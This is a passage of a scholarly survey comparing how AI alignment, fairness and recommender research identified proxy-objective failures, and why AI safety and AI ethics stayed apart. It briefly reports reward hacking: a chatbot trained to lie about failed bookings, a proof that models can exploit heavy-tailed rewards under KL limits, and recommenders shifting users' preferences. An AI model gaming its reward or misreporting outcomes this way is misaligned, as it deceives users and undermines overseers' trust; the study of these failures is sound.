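*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) provides terms for the distinction. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example, a developer named Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment if Mark is dismayed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal, and as a failure of social alignment if he carries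 on despite knowing about the polarization.

The software and its effects are identical in the two versions. To tell which failure has occurred, an outsider needs evidence about Mark, which is why internal memos and courtroom testimony matter so much in the dispute over platforms. A feed could move from one category to the other without a change to its code. If Facebook sincerely wanted the meaningful interaction it announced in 2018, its ranking was at first a direct failure. By 2020 the company knew of the problem and still put its metric first, so the description of a social failure fits better.

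People disagree about what society should want, so Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially misaligned only if its choices contradict something on which there is general agreement. Their examples include saving lives and not actively discriminating against minorities. Nobody at the hospital set out to discriminate, but few people would defend giving less help to equally sick patients because they are Black. There is much less agreement about how much political argument belongs in a feed, or how many hours of video are too many, so it is easier to show that the hospital software is socially misaligned than to show that a feed is.

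Fairness researchers have less need to determine what the operator intended. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) measures the decision maker's utility separately from fairness toward the people subject to the decisions, and *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also treats them as separate objectives. Under this separation, a system can serve its operator perfectly and still be unfair. Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, ask who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects that power to ownership and control of data and algorithms.

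Alignment researchers were slower to take this up. Korinek and Balwit reviewed several prominent definitions of alignment and found that many referred to "we" or "humans" without saying which humans. Paul Christiano's definition is specific, calling an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants, but the operator may want something that harms everyone else. More recent work has narrowed the difference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts an assistant as misaligned if it benefits its developer at society's expense.

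The disagreement over whose goal counts is partly about how to define misalignment. Everyone can accept that a feed may serve its owner's goals and harm its users. But people who define misalignment by the operator's goal will look for an engineering mistake in such a feed, and may find none.

### What the remedies have in common

Fairness researchers usually advise examining the label before building anything. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Critics of recommender systems want platforms to ask users what they value and to model the conflict between impulse and judgment.

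Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the system leaves unchanged every attribute that its objective omits, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This requires the system to avoid affecting a long and mostly unknown list of things. In the second, a person revises the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most in the current state of the world. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the system might be wasteful, the person can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off at once.

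Replacing cost with chronic conditions amounts to one round of such revision, so the remedies overlap more than the diagnoses do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, however, assumes that the designer sees the true state of the world before each revision. In the hospital case, a developer who checks predictions only against cost cannot see T falling and so has no reason to revise P.

Limits on optimization help with only one kind of error. In the example above, an agency with heavy-tailed errors could avoid most of the damage by admitting 8% of applicants instead of 0.05%. That would do nothing for group B, for which the agency would have to add a point to everyone's scores or find a better measure.

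Even where limits are the right idea, the usual ones may not work. Chatbot developers often penalize a model during training for drifting too far from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to its original behavior. It can do this by very rarely producing an extremely overrated answer. If the heavy tail comes entirely from error, the model can earn this reward without becoming any more useful. They note that capping the reward prevents this.

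### What each field overlooked

The alignment theorems concern the average value of what a system selects, or the utility of a single designer, and neither quantity shows who is affected by the error. In the first half of the table above, average need stayed near its maximum while group B lost all its places, which would count as a success under a theorem about averages. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave how to combine several people's preferences to future work, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do for how biased training data affects fairness.

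Researchers outside alignment also treat error as noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues observe that social scientists have paid less attention to errors in outcomes than to errors in inputs, perhaps because they often assume that outcome errors are random. Fairness researchers had strong reasons to doubt this assumption, because they had seen what arrest records and medical bills leave out. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes prediction of a mismeasured proxy as a separate mechanism of bias that is harder to detect than others.

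Fairness researchers mostly studied systems that could do little to change their own scores. A better cost model reproduces the error in its label more exactly, but it doesn't introduce new kinds of error. Alignment researchers expected more capable systems to introduce them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this as a general difference between the fields, in which ethics research addresses injustice and tangible harms, while safety research tries to anticipate risks from AI capabilities.

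The experiments of Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to lie about failed bookings, support part of that expectation. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted that models would one day be capable enough to manipulate their proxy, but considered the models in its own experiments too weak to do so. Two years later, Williams and colleagues found such behavior in a small model.

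A system can also change its evaluation by changing people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift toward whatever a recommender shows, and a test that underestimates the drift. Across many candidate recommenders, the test results had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But of 100,000 candidates, the one with the best test result scored 986 on satisfaction, when the best available score was 56,539. They claim only that a test on fixed data cannot rule out this behavior in real recommenders, not that it occurs.

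Fairness researchers did identify some feedback loops, such as the one in predictive policing. But they mostly did not consider a system that finds the loop by itself because training rewards it for doing so.

### How far "outer misalignment" fits each case

The 2019 definition of outer misalignment fits the hospital software if its programmers wanted to predict need, and the evidence suggests they did. The term is accurate but leaves out the racial pattern, which "label choice bias" describes better. Hubinger's stricter 2020 definition concerns models whose aims would lead to dangerous actions if fully pursued, so it barely applies to a program that predicts bills.

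Not all of the other cases from fairness research are outer misalignment. If a court wants to predict crime but trains its model on arrests, the model is outer misaligned. If the admissions staff at St George's wanted a program to reproduce their decisions, the program did what they intended, and the fault was in the intention. A bank that sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted has an accurate label but no data on repayment by the applicants it rejected. If the bank treated this as outer misalignment, it would look for a better label instead of the better data it needs.

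Whether a feed counts as a case of outer misalignment depends on the company's motives under the 2019 definition but not under the 2025 wording. Critics who use the term without defining it risk arguing about what it means with a company that is getting what it wants from its feed.

The fit is closest for chatbots. In both the GPT-4o update and Meta's version 12, training optimized strongly for a flawed proxy, and the people who chose the proxy agreed that it had failed.

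## Whether the problem was recognized independently

Researchers in all three communities saw that a system can do well on a proxy and badly on its target. They may have recognized this independently, learned it from one another, or all taken it from older work in economics and psychology. The answer affects how much credit each field deserves. It also affects how much difference each field made, since an idea that several groups found unaided would probably have been found without any one of them.

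### Evidence of independence

Dates can sometimes establish independence, because researchers cannot learn of a problem from work that does not exist yet. If the earlier work was available, a citation can show that researchers knew of it. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that they did not, because researchers also pick up ideas from talks, blog posts and colleagues. An author who worked in two fields is likely to have carried ideas between them, but only after entering the second. Two groups may also have used the same source. If both took the idea from Goodhart, they did not copy each other, but they did not discover Goodhart's law independently either.

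### The earliest statements

Alignment researchers began with thought experiments. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky considered a proposal to teach machines to value human happiness by having them recognize smiling faces, and warned that a powerful machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a machine that makes people smile by paralyzing their faces into permanent grins. In both examples, a smile is a proxy for happiness, much as a "love" reaction is on Facebook.

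*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) moved the discussion to ordinary machine learning. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot. A designer might notice that the robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour the bleach down the drain.

Recommender researchers had real products to criticize. Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan argued in *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* (2006) that the recommendations that score best on standard accuracy tests are sometimes not the most useful. The table lists these works with others from earlier sections.

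| Year | Field | Who | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Recommender systems | McNee, Riedl and Konstan | Accurate recommendations may not be useful |
| 2008 | Alignment | Yudkowsky | A machine that values smiles may not value happiness |
| 2012 | Recommender systems | YouTube | Ranking by clicks rewards misleading titles |
| 2014 | Alignment | Bostrom | A machine can satisfy the wording of a goal disastrously |
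| 2014 | Fairness | Barocas and Selbst | The choice of what to predict can disadvantage a protected group |
| 2016 | Alignment | Amodei and colleagues | Wrong objectives have general causes |
| 2016 | Recommender systems | Ekstrand and Willemsen | Behavior is an incomplete guide to what users want |
| 2017 | Fairness | Mullainathan and Obermeyer | Medical records reflect access to care as well as illness |

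All three lists could start earlier. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality reported in 1988 on the St George's admissions program, which had copied the staff's prejudices. Rodriguez and Watkins proposed in 2009 that recommenders should serve human flourishing. These beginnings are so scattered that it makes little sense to ask which field was first.

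The dates are more informative for 2019, when several of the best-known works appeared within months of each other. The journal Science received the hospital study on March 8. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "outer alignment" in June, so the study's idea cannot have come from their paper. The general idea could have come from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, whose work was years old by then.

### What the reference lists show

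Obermeyer and colleagues cite 45 works in the main text of the hospital study, none of them about AI alignment. Their discussion of labels relies on Passi and Barocas's research on problem formulation and on the 2017 paper about medical records. They also cite a description of Netflix's recommender system as a precedent, because it shows that private companies invest heavily in better labels to predict what consumers will do, rather than as another system that optimizes the wrong thing. They probably would not have used Netflix as a positive example if they had taken their idea from critics of recommender systems.

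Amodei and colleagues knew of fairness research. They say they strongly support it, but they list it with privacy and security as a related problem, and describe it as the question of how to keep machine-learning systems from discriminating. One of the six fairness papers they cite, on hiring algorithms, seems to be an earlier version of a paper that Obermeyer and colleagues cite under a different title. Obermeyer and colleagues use it to support the point that hiring algorithms predict supervisors' ratings, which are open to racial and gender bias. Amodei and colleagues may therefore have had a case of a badly chosen label in their own reference list, but they treated it as a problem of discrimination and not of wrong objectives.

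Amodei and colleagues also expected little harm from software that only makes recommendations, writing that such systems typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with systems that control industrial machinery. Their example was speech software, and they did not mention social media feeds. However, one of their examples of reward hacking, taken from machine-learning researchers who studied ad placement, involves clicks. A program that shows popular ads in larger type makes those ads still more popular, so clicks no longer indicate which ads are most useful. Amodei and colleagues thought such a fault would usually cause a temporary loss of revenue.

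A paper may also be connected to alignment research without citing any. Milli and colleagues cite 16 works in their study of Twitter notifications, none of them on alignment. But Smitha Milli, the first author, had earlier co-written *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), an alignment paper about machines that treat the reward they are given as evidence of what the designer wanted. In the Twitter study, Milli and colleagues likewise treat clicks and replies as evidence of value, not as value itself. In the acknowledgments, they thank Tom Everitt, who had written about AI systems that tamper with their own rewards.

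### Shared ancestors

Social scientists had described much the same failure in people and institutions decades earlier. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward professors for research. Goodhart's law dates from the same year. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt that number.

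In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the problem mathematically for an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between preparing pupils for a test and teaching them to reason, and x hours on either task produce √x units of learning. A teacher on a flat salary has no financial reason to neglect either task, and spending five hours on each produces 2√5, or about 4.5, units. If pay depends only on test scores, the teacher spends all ten hours on the test, which produces √10, or about 3.2, units. Weak incentives can therefore be better than strong ones when an employer cannot measure everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, which raises revenue while community well-being falls to zero, has a very similar structure.

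These works are about how measures become distorted when people respond to incentives. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had started a separate line of research in 1955 with *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A test can lack construct validity even if nobody tries to game it.

Alignment researchers drew mostly on the research on incentives. Amodei and colleagues cite Goodhart, and in 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared alignment to writing contracts, which cannot cover every eventuality. Jacobs and Wallach brought the research on measurement into the study of fairness, and Milli and colleagues cite the professional standards for psychological tests. These sources may help explain why alignment researchers concentrated on optimization while fairness researchers concentrated on errors in the data.

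The two lines of work partly overlap. Mullainathan and Obermeyer adapted the title of their 2021 paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, from Kerr. Campbell contributed to both lines, since he and Donald Fiske introduced the checks for convergent and discriminant validity in 1959.

Folklore was another common source. Wiener mentioned stories about magic wishes that go wrong, and alignment researchers retell the story of King Midas. In a book chapter written after the 2016 American election, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called the algorithms that spread fake news "digital djinns given poorly framed instructions". He could have learned the comparison from an alignment researcher, but anyone who knows the story of Aladdin could have thought of it.

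The three communities drew on common earlier sources, which weakens the claim that they recognized the problem independently. If two students give the same correct answer after reading it in a textbook, their agreement is little evidence of how easy the question was. None of the three communities can claim to have discovered that measures diverge from what they are supposed to measure.

Fairness and recommender researchers can still claim to have found where the problem occurs in their own systems. They had to discover separately from Kerr and Goodhart that hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, and that users who can't stop watching look the same in the data as users who are enjoying themselves.

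### People and papers that crossed over

There is little sign of contact between alignment researchers and critics of recommender systems until about 2018. That changed in May 2019, when Vendrov and Nixon posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who look for the most effective ways of doing good. The post proposed that effective altruists work on making feeds serve their users. It took its case from critics of social media, opening with quotations from the Center for Humane Technology and a former Facebook vice president, and drew its proposed methods from alignment research, including *Concrete Problems*.

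Vendrov and Nixon argued mainly that work on feeds would provide practice for aligning more advanced AI, because companies could quickly test methods on billions of users. They also estimated the direct benefit. People together spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million years each year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% was a guess, and Vendrov reported "very low confidence" that the post's scores for the problem's importance meant anything.

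The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the post gave little evidence of harm. He also thought that anyone mainly concerned about advanced AI should work on it directly. Vendrov later agreed about the evidence, and in 2021 a note was added to the post calling it "quite weak and speculative". Another commenter, who worked on Netflix's recommender, did not know how anyone would measure whether it was aligned with users' interests.

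*Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, is the best-known alignment text on feeds. It was published on October 8, 2019, according to Goodreads, just over two weeks before *Science* published the hospital study. Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximize clicks can succeed by changing its users. People with more extreme political views are more predictable, he says, so making users more extreme can increase clicks.

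Russell's claim went further than those of most critics. Harris and others accused companies of exploiting people's existing weaknesses, whereas Russell described a system that alters its environment to get more reward, as alignment researchers had long feared. This is possible in principle if an algorithm plans ahead. But Russell also said it had already happened, and that the consequences included the resurgence of fascism. The experiments on feeds, which found small effects on polarization or none, don't support a claim that strong. Russell later studied the question with Hadfield-Menell, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, the team proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that interfere less with how users' preferences would naturally develop.

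*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) explicitly presents recommender design as a case of the alignment problem and recommends several methods from alignment research. Its authors also include Nixon and Hadfield-Menell. An employer had kept Vendrov's and Nixon's names off earlier versions.

The following year, Hadfield-Menell and Michael Ekstrand, who in 2016 had criticized the field's reliance on behavior, both helped write *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The borrowing has continued in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which cites the 2021 paper along with economists' work on addiction and the limits of revealed preference.

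Fairness and recommender research were linked partly by a few people who worked in both. Mullainathan co-wrote the hospital study and developed the two-selves model with Kleinberg and Raghavan. The three had also written a 2016 paper on conflicts between definitions of fairness, which the hospital study cites. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Twitter study, had helped write a textbook on fairness in machine learning.

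Direct exchange between fairness and alignment researchers is harder to find. One example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which reexamines the 2016 agenda of Amodei and colleagues in light of real harms to affected groups. It points out that a reward can benefit the company that deploys a system while being inherently harmful to another population. The 2016 agenda had mostly described outcomes that the designer neither expected nor wanted.

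### A verdict for each pair

The evidence supports different conclusions for different pairs of fields and different periods.

| Fields | Through 2018 | From 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and fairness | Probably independent | Hospital study probably independent; some contact later |
| Alignment and recommender criticism | Probably independent | Not independent |
| Fairness and recommender criticism | Probably independent | Not independent from 2020 |

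The case for independent recognition is strongest for alignment and fairness. The two fields started from different examples, used different vocabularies and had few known authors in common. Amodei and colleagues cited fairness papers but did not connect them with wrong objectives, so knowing about fairness research did not lead them to its analysis of labels.

Amodei and colleagues took their example about clicks from research on advertising, so they did not recognize the problem independently of everyone who worked with systems that predict clicks. But there is no sign that they drew on people who criticized such systems on users' behalf. Statements by alignment researchers after May 2019 that feeds optimize the wrong thing do not independently confirm the critics' findings, because the forum post relied on those critics.

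Recommender criticism stopped being independent of fairness research with the Twitter study, which took its language of measurement from Jacobs and Wallach. It is less clear whether the two-selves model was independent, because its authors had worked on fairness, but the model itself uses ideas about impulse and self-control from behavioral economics.

Any of the early verdicts could be wrong, because people may have discussed the problem in conversations that nobody recorded. Harris was working at Google in 2013, and three years later several of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems* also worked there. Nothing suggests that he discussed the subject with them, but a reference list would not show it if he had.

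### Whether others would have found it anyway

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. Calculus and natural selection are famous examples. Merton thought that even most discoveries with one known discoverer would have been made by others too, if the first publication had not led rivals to stop. If this is right, few discoveries depend on any one person or group.

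A simple model makes the reasoning precise. Suppose that many groups each have a small, independent chance of finding an idea, and that m groups find it on average. If one group had never existed, the probability that at least one other would have found the idea is about

1 − e⁻ᵐ

This is 63% if m is 1 and 95% if m is 3. Three communities found the proxy problem, but that doesn't show that m is 3. A single idea is a very small sample, and people tend to ask whether an idea was found independently when they already know that several groups found it.

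Economists and psychologists had already published the basic idea that a measure can diverge from its target. Because the three communities shared these sources, their recognition of the problem was less independent, but the idea would almost certainly have survived even if any one of the communities had not existed.

Merton's critics doubt that researchers working separately often make the same discovery. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued in 1981 that a community decides afterward what counts as a discovery. In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin examined claims that several economists had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment in the 1930s. He compared the central message of each work, ignoring remarks made in passing, and by that standard most of the claims failed.

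By Patinkin's rule, the hospital study and *Concrete Problems* are also different discoveries. The hospital study's central message is that one badly chosen label produced racial bias, while *Concrete Problems* is mainly about the general causes of wrong objectives. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers should look for general remedies because the same causes, such as goals that a system can only partly observe, keep recurring. They were answering an objection they anticipated, that each wrong objective is just one designer's mistake. They expected the problem to get worse as systems became more capable and autonomous.

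The hospital study therefore doesn't show that someone else would have written *Concrete Problems*. Fairness researchers did develop a general account of their own, since Jacobs and Wallach's analysis applies to any construct, but it was about measurement. The parts of the alignment account with the fewest parallels elsewhere are the theorems about extreme optimization and the prediction that capable systems would find flaws in their rewards on their own, although Holmström and Milgrom had already worked out part of the mathematics.

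Alignment researchers would not necessarily have found the hospital bias either. The general theory was available, but finding the bias required obtaining the algorithm's scores and comparing them with patients' records. As late as 2025, Google DeepMind's report on AI safety omitted bad labels as a possible cause of biased loan decisions.

Technology companies provide the best evidence of how people handle the problem without a general theory. By 2014, Yahoo and Facebook were using time spent on a page to counter clickbait. According to Stray and colleagues, companies usually notice a type of unwanted content, train a model to recognize it and then adjust the ranking. This works for many problems, but it deals with them one at a time, often after they are widespread, and fixing one can cause another. For example, replacing clicks with time spent can lead to addiction.

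The paper suggests four improvements: standard measures of well-being, a role for users in designing the system, software that learns people's values through interaction, and recommendations based on considered judgments. Only the third relies mainly on techniques from alignment research. Governments and economists had developed measures of well-being, and the paper's example of shared design comes from a food donation service. For considered judgments, the paper cites what it calls converging arguments from alignment, political philosophy and bioethics. A recommender team that had never heard of alignment could have proposed most of these improvements.

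The methods used to train chatbots also had precursors. *Concrete Problems* suggested training a model to predict a reward that is impractical to measure every time, and in 2017 two of its coauthors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, helped develop a version based on human comparisons. But the paper credits a 2014 robotics paper with using direct human feedback in this way. Other researchers would probably have developed reward models anyway, though perhaps later and with less attention to how a system might exploit them.

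An early discovery can be worth a lot even if it was inevitable, because people benefit from it in the meantime. Vendrov and Nixon considered this in discussing the most serious objection to their proposal, that recommender alignment would "happen anyway". They accepted that it probably would, once someone showed that it was practical and profitable, and tried to estimate how much sooner it could come. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that point three years closer. In their most optimistic case, one good paper or prototype would gain five years. In their most pessimistic case, companies were already doing enough and extra work would gain nothing.

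Companies made some of these changes without waiting for such a field. YouTube gave up clicks as its main target in 2012, and by 2021 it was predicting viewers' survey answers. But in 2025 Meta was still training its AI characters to increase engagement, so not every company was moving in the direction Vendrov and Nixon expected.

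## Why AI safety and AI ethics research stayed largely separate

Fairness and alignment researchers probably recognized the proxy problem independently, and they mostly kept working apart afterward. Two teams have tried to measure how separate the wider fields of AI ethics and AI safety are, one by looking at who writes papers together and the other by checking whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both found a wide gap, although some of their figures make it look wider than it is.

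### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of these conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, so researchers from both fields publish there. Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They gave each paper a score:

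safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper that scores 1 is purely about safety, one that scores 0 is purely about ethics, and one that scores in between is mixed. Each author gets a combined score for all their papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main analysis covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the co-authorship ties they counted, 83.1% joined two people from the same camp. They also report separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%). These imply that about half of the ties would have stayed within a camp if people had ignored camps when choosing co-authors, so the preference for one's own camp is strong.

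However, 51% of the authors were mixed. The three percentages fit together arithmetically only if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left out ties to mixed authors or assigned those authors to a camp. If they left them out, the 83.1% ignores the people most likely to work across the divide. There are many such people. If every author had written exactly two papers, picked at random from the collection, 59% would have counted as mixed, which is not far above the actual share. (Authors with many papers would nearly all be mixed by chance, so the true difference is larger.)

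Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the figure was 21.5%. The two groups are therefore farther apart than chance would explain, but not by much.

They conclude that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because 58.0% of the shortest chains between the camps ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Prolific authors connect almost any two groups in a network like this, even random ones, so the result is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

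Sorting papers by keyword also cannot detect when two papers describe the same problem in different terms. Suppose one paper shows that a hospital's cost labels understate illness, and another shows that a robot's reward omits something its designers value. The first would probably match only ethics keywords and the second only safety keywords, so the pair would count as evidence of separation even if the two analyses were identical. Co-authorship data also miss people who read each other's work but never collaborate.

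### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers discuss, using a collection of 3,555 papers that includes safety preprints, which Roytburg and Miller excluded. They had a language model score each available text from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it combines the two fields' concepts or methods. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as high, so the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

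| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |

In confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other field. In coexistence, they present the other field's concerns alongside their own without discussing where the two conflict. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

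Of all the papers, 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. Most of these never referred to it (75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers), and the rest mentioned it only in passing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show that anyone refused. For example, an author who trains a program to find doors in a maze has no particular reason to mention racial bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also do not compare their 95.4% figure with other pairs of neighboring fields, so it is hard to judge how unusual it is.

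The classification is uncertain too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the model. Their agreement with it was initially modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where convinced, so the higher figures are not an independent check. They also examined only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers that the model had called disengaged. If the model was wrong about 2% of the 3,400, the number of engaged papers would rise from 163 to about 230. That would still be less than 7% of the total, so the broad result would not change.

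Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters in each field question what safety claims and evaluations can establish. One ethics paper argues that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they are meant to measure. A safety paper warns that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation. Both objections concern construct validity, or whether a test score, which is a proxy, reflects what the tester cares about. Yet this theme is most common in the papers that merely coexist with the other field, so researchers in the two fields often make the same argument without answering each other.

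AI safety and AI ethics researchers engage with each other's work mainly over values. Roughly 30% of the confrontational and bridging papers discuss moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the confrontational or bridging papers discuss how to make models robust against attacks or unusual inputs, while 20% of disengaged papers do.

### Different training and standards of evidence

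The two fields grew out of different disciplines. Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, whereas AI safety began with philosophers' arguments about superintelligence and then became a branch of machine learning. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that the quarrels of 2023 were "rooted in conflicting epistemologies", or different ideas of what counts as knowledge. In this account, safety researchers tend to be functionalists, who judge a system by what it does with a given input, while ethics researchers tend to be constructivists, who hold that a system's meaning and effects depend on the society around it.

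Suppose a functionalist and a constructivist both want to evaluate a chatbot that answers medical questions. The functionalist would give it a fixed set of questions and count the correct answers. The constructivist would also ask who wrote the questions, which patients will rely on the answers, and whether those patients can see a doctor instead. Each could reasonably think the other had misunderstood the purpose of the evaluation.

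Johnson offers this as only one way to frame the dispute, and it describes some ethics researchers poorly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved theorems about fairness, and the hospital study relied on records and statistics. If method alone explained the separation, these researchers should have had little trouble working with alignment researchers.

A survey supports a weaker version of the explanation. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety, ethics and related areas and interviewed 17 of them. They asked how useful studies with human participants would be for investigating four risks, compared with automated methods. Technical researchers favored human studies less than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated less often with people from other disciplines.

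The interviews suggest how these preferences persist. A technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher answered that kind of doubt by saying "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are good. One doctoral student, whose advisor cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another researcher avoided studies with human participants for fear that theorists would dismiss such work as "'woman' research".

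On average, survey participants rated lack of time and lack of funding as the biggest obstacles to human studies, well above doubts about their usefulness. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had planned a study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a grant.

Survey respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious the four risks were, even though these included both human extinction and biased decisions. One interviewee said, "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". This is some evidence that methods divide researchers more than priorities do. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so they probably heard from few people who think the other field is worthless.

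Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a larger difference in published work. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But they defined ethics research as work on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so the difference in how often papers mentioned harms follows partly from that definition. The heavy use of automated metrics is better evidence, because nothing in their definition of safety research required it.

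### Forums, conferences and money

AI safety researchers built many of their own institutions outside universities. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways the community formed and spread its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer could learn the field's main questions and vocabulary, and possibly find a job, without meeting an ethics researcher. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research practice, draws on that paper to warn of a monoculture in which close-knit researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, suggests that the community avoided some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

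Separate forums cannot fully explain the split, because researchers still wrote mainly with others in their own field even though most of the conferences Roytburg and Miller studied are open to both. But forums may still have contributed, since people often choose co-authors before they choose a conference, and may well have met them through a forum or a fellowship.

Many of the safety institutions grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Some effective altruists are longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born. To see how much this can matter, suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If 100 trillion people might live in the future, and they count equally, the figure is 100 million.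 A donor who accepts the second calculation will find it hard to justify spending on almost anything else, including work to fix biased hospital software.

Ethics researchers have objected to this influence for years. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies discrimination in AI systems, wrote in Wired that effective altruism was pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues in an interview that at joint events "the safety groups have money and presence".

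Separate funders may have kept the fields apart, but nobody has tested this properly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding and other economic interests may be the main cause of the open hostility, and leave the question to others. The separation could also have led to the separate funding, if donors supported safety research because academics in other fields were already neglecting it.

### The open letters of 2023

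The disagreement became a public fight in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause work on the most powerful models for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

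Critics responded within weeks. A June editorial in Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". At a human rights conference the same month, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had invested heavily in AI and now warned of its dangers.

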